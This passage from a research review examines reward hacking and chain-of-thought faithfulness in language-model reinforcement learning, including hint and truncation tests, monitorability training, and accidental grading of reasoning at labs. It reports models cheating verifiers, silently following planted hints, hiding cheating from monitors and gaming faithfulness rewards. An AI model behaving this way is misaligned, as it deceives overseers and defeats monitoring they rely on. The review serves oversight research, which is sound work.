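*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter design than any of the three faithfulness studies. One model supplies the reward, and a panel of three frontier models from different families evaluates the result. A criterion counts as met only if all three agree. The researchers also compared the panel members with human graders. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong judge.

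## Do step rewards make the written reasoning a true account of how the model reached its answer?

A judge can compare a reasoning step with a supplied document because both are text. It is harder to check whether the step matches the computation the model used to reach its answer, because none of the PRMs or judges described so far reads the network's activations.

### Equal text earns equal reward

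Suppose one policy works out the answer 98 as it writes rollout A, while a second has memorised 98 and writes the same four lines. A PRM, a model judge and an answer check calculate their scores from the question and the text, so both policies get the same reward, and no later gate or normalisation can separate them. Wang, Tian and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that answer checks cannot distinguish careful deduction from a guess with invented reasoning. Scoring the steps excludes texts with visible errors, but any computation that produces an error-free text still gets the full score.

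A step score can even reward a false account of the reasoning more than a true one. Suppose the second policy sometimes writes "I remember that this sum is 98" instead of the invented derivation in rollout A. A judge of validity might score the true statement 0.2, because it justifies nothing, and the derivation 0.9. With a correctness gate, the total rewards are 1.2 and 1.9, so training makes the invented derivation more common.

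A scorer that is given only the written steps cannot directly reward them for matching the computation that produced the answer. Its rewards might still favor faithful steps indirectly, if the model writes sound steps more reliably when its answer depends on them. Whether this happens depends on how much the problem requires the model to write out intermediate steps.

### Problems that need the writing

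A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so a long enough calculation has to pass its intermediate results through the text. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) cites a 2025 finding that models have more difficulty evading a monitor when a task requires them to compute in the written reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. To score this dependence, called causal importance, they cut the reasoning at many points, made the model answer each time, and compared the probability of the original answer with its probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means that the answer was settled before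 the reasoning began. The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1.

They then trained the model to answer the same tasks without any reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had mattered little and was too vague for another model to follow, the reasoning model scored about 5 percentage points lower than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks it scored 18 points higher. The written reasoning helped produce the answer on tasks where the model needed it. A larger model can do more without writing, though, so a frontier model may not need to write out its reasoning on a problem where a 3-billion-parameter model must.

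Written reasoning can contribute to an answer and still omit something else that influenced it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three requirements. The reasoning should be sufficient to determine the answer, complete, so that it includes everything from the prompt that influenced the answer, and necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. A policy's answer might depend on its written arithmetic even though a hint the text never mentions decides between two results. Jia and colleagues also point out that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone", since someone has to alter the reasoning and observe the effect.

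### What a progress reward adds

A progress reward can involve such a test. When the trainer estimates the chance of a correct answer by having the policy continue from its own text, the reward depends on the policy as well as the text. The policy that memorised 98 has a nearly 100% chance of success before it writes anything, so its steps would receive about zero reward. A policy that starts with a 75% chance and needs its steps to reach the answer would receive 0.25 in total as its chance rises to 100%. A judge of fluency would give both policies the same reward.

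Rewarding steps for progress gives the policy a weaker incentive to rely on its written reasoning than it may seem to. When progress is measured with the policy's own continuations, the average update points in the same direction as it would under the outcome reward, so the step reward adds no pressure to rely on the text. Measuring progress with a separate model changes that direction, but that model's estimate depends only on the question and the text, so the same text receives the same reward whether or not the policy relied on it. This also applies to a process reward model (PRM) trained to predict Monte Carlo labels.

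Continuing from the text also shows only that a step helps, not that it helps for the reason written in it. The false third step in rollout B is an example.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of completeness adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor indicates that the answer is 32". *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is the usual reference for this test on reasoning models. The researchers ask each question with and without the hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The rate of acknowledgment differs greatly between models. On a set of difficult science questions, Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%.

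Outcome-only training seems to make models less likely to disclose that they used a hint. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. As training went on, the model became less and less likely to acknowledge a hint when its answer followed one. Two other teams, whose experiments are described below, measured declines of one to two points. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a larger fall in faithfulness, of 10 to 14 points. The effect may depend on the training data, since Fu and colleagues cite work in which outcome rewards made reasoning more informative to monitors.

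One weakness of the test is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider one option, and the reasoning might then accurately report why that option seemed right.

The other weakness is that an answer can match the hint by chance. Suppose a policy gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and 50 of 100 with it, and a monitor reading the reasoning flags 30 of those 50. If the hint caused 30 of the 50 answers, the monitor may have caught all 30, or it may have flagged the 20 that would have occurred anyway and only 10 that the hint caused. Fu and colleagues proved that the true detection rate lies between these limits, here 33% and 100%. The choice of limit can change the conclusion. After one of their training methods, a 4-billion-parameter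 model's score on one type of hint rose by 12.5 points using the upper limit and fell by 6.2 using the lower one.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Another test checks how early in a solution the answer is already fixed. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cuts a solution at various percentages of its length, forces the model to answer at each cut, and records how often the answer earns the reward. For mathematics, it samples five answers per cut. The area under the resulting curve is high if the model could have earned the reward early. If we cut rollout A after its first line, the policy that memorised 98 would still answer 98, while a policy that depends on its steps would usually fail.

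To create models known to cheat, the researchers trained them on hard mathematics problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem number. They confirmed the cheating by substituting a wrong number and checking whether the model still solved the problem. The truncation test then separated cheating from honest solutions with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In a programming version of the experiment, the truncation test scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

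Another experiment used a faulty verifier that accepted any negative number. Models learned to reason normally and add a minus sign to the final answer. A monitor reading the reasoning could hardly detect this, but when the models were forced to answer before they finished reasoning, their answers were already negative.

A model may answer early because it finds the problem easy, not because it is cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues set their threshold at the model's average score before training, which works only if honest improvement doesn't also make answers available earlier. In their honest training runs, the score stayed flat.

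### Training for faithfulness, then testing it

None of the PRM or progress-reward experiments in the earlier sections ran a hint or truncation test after training. Pham and colleagues used a step reward but measured support from the supplied text. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares process and outcome rewards directly, but it measures correct answers, logical form, length and agreement with reference steps, all of which a reader can assess without altering the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes rewarding each step's causal effect on the answer. The closest experiments with detailed results reward the reasoning as a whole.

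*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cuts a policy's reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and has three "listener" models continue from each cut. The policy earns a point whenever a listener reaches the policy's own answer, whether or not it is correct. This resembles a progress reward without subtracting a baseline, so any reasoning earns the full reward on a question that the listeners can solve unaided. The full method adds a second stage of training on correct answers.

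The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. The last two columns show how much accuracy drops when researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. Higher values mean that the answer depends more on the written reasoning.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Hint disclosed | Reasoning cut short | Mistakes inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
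| Right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Listener agreement, then right answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Disclosing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The full method improved all four measures, though disclosure rose by only 2.5 points. Rewarding disclosure directly (last row) raised it by more than 12 points but left the answers less dependent on the reasoning than before training. A policy can therefore learn to mention hints without relying more on its written reasoning.

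In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning whose order matters. They shuffled the lines of each solution and measured how much less likely the final answer became. Solutions with wrong answers received none of this reward, a form of correctness gate. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and compared the shuffling reward with four other added rewards. They then planted hints in questions from 27 datasets.

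The table's last column is a rough estimate of how often a hint changed the answer without that influence appearing in the written reasoning. The estimate assumes that the reported sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model adopted the hint.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Hint disclosed | Sycophancy rate | Hint followed silently (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.2% | 10.6% | 8% |
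| None | 18.8% | 13.9% | 11% |
| Answer changes when reasoning is cut | 4.8% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Causal importance | 10.7% | 19.1% | 17% |
| Answer changes when mistakes are inserted | 16.1% | 15.9% | 13% |
| Another model can follow the reasoning | 13.3% | 10.6% | 9% |
| Answer less likely when lines are shuffled | 34.0% | 21.8% | 14% |

Shuffling was the only reward that raised disclosure above its starting level. But the model trained with it also followed hints twice as often as the untrained model, so even with a higher disclosure rate, there were probably more cases where it followed a hint without disclosing it, which a monitor could miss.

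The truncation rewards show how a policy can game a test of whether its answer depends on its reasoning. If the reasoning never establishes the answer, cutting the reasoning easily changes the answer. Policies trained with the first and second of these added rewards wrote about 350 and 316 tokens per solution, compared with 1,890 under outcome rewards alone, and only 27% and 30% of their solutions explicitly derived the answer. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes discouraged the policy from correcting itself. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had reported more concrete intermediate steps when they used the causal-importance reward on Qwen2.5, so the exploit may depend on the model or the training setup.

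The shuffling reward also depends only on the text, because a frozen copy of the starting model computes it, so two policies that write the same text earn the same reward. Its effect on disclosure must therefore come from an association between ordered, usable text and honest reporting, which may not persist with longer training.

### Should graders see the reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether to reward the reasoning directly. Those in favour can point out that when only outcomes are rewarded, models often become less likely to disclose what influenced their answers, and the answers often depend less on the written reasoning. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe the role of hints, added evidence and pressure to deceive. One version of the training used rewards from judges that read the reasoning. Detection by separate monitors generally improved after training.

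The opposing case starts from the use of written reasoning as evidence of how a model is behaving. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance to monitor models through their chain of thought, or written reasoning, a "new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning, actions and outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert unit tests. Related OpenAI work found that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop. If graders reward reasoning for looking good, the absence of visible problems is weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

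A PRM reads and grades the reasoning, so a strict rule against graders that do this would exclude most of the methods in this report. Scoring arithmetic is different from punishing a confession, but a validity score can have a similar effect, for example when it rewards an invented derivation more than an admission that 98 came from memory.

Reasoning can also become less clear and complete without a grader judging it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that applied only to correct solutions. No grader judged what the reasoning said, but over 200 training steps the reasoning's rating for completeness and clarity on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

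Anwar and colleagues propose training for monitorability without showing the policy a monitor's verdicts. Their reward compares rollouts of the same prompt. A rollout's reasoning gets a higher reward if it makes that rollout's output more likely, by the policy's own probabilities, than the other rollouts' reasoning does. Decorative reasoning gets no reward because the output is equally likely after any rollout's reasoning. Sound reasoning also gets none if every rollout soundly reaches the same short answer. A further penalty discourages the policy from changing what a given piece of reasoning leads to, and so from inventing a private code.

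They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter programming model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that pass hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating solutions the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other solutions it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

This is a substantial recovery, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

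Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and alter how the model is updated, without needing a grader to read the reasoning. In their most successful version, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. When they gave the mathematics policy wrong hints, it followed them about as often as a normally trained one, but in around 90% of those cases its reasoning at least implicitly reflected the hint. In a code-repair experiment, the policy kept cheating on visible tests but described the cheat in its reasoning much more often.

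### What the laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI describes CoT monitoring as one of several layers of defence, useful in both training and deployment. Developers have nevertheless exposed reasoning to graders by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collects Anthropic's disclosures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning to graders, apparently because it had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on CoT monitoring in its own risk assessment.

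OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders had seen the reasoning during part of several models' training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores and little change in its measure of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees that serious damage is unlikely, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

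The remaining concern is that training could remove rare statements without changing the general monitorability score. For example, a model might mention a goal of gaining power in one of every thousand affected rollouts, and graders might mark down only those. Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed such warning signs at roughly 3%. It also thinks other causes may matter more, such as training on visible outputs, which can change the reasoning as a side effect, or training new models on text from older ones.

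Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders receive. If the reasoning is exposed to graders in 8% of episodes, the sample will almost certainly include one of them, but if it is exposed in 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%. An automated check could cover far more cases by changing only the reasoning in a rollout and seeing whether the reward changes.
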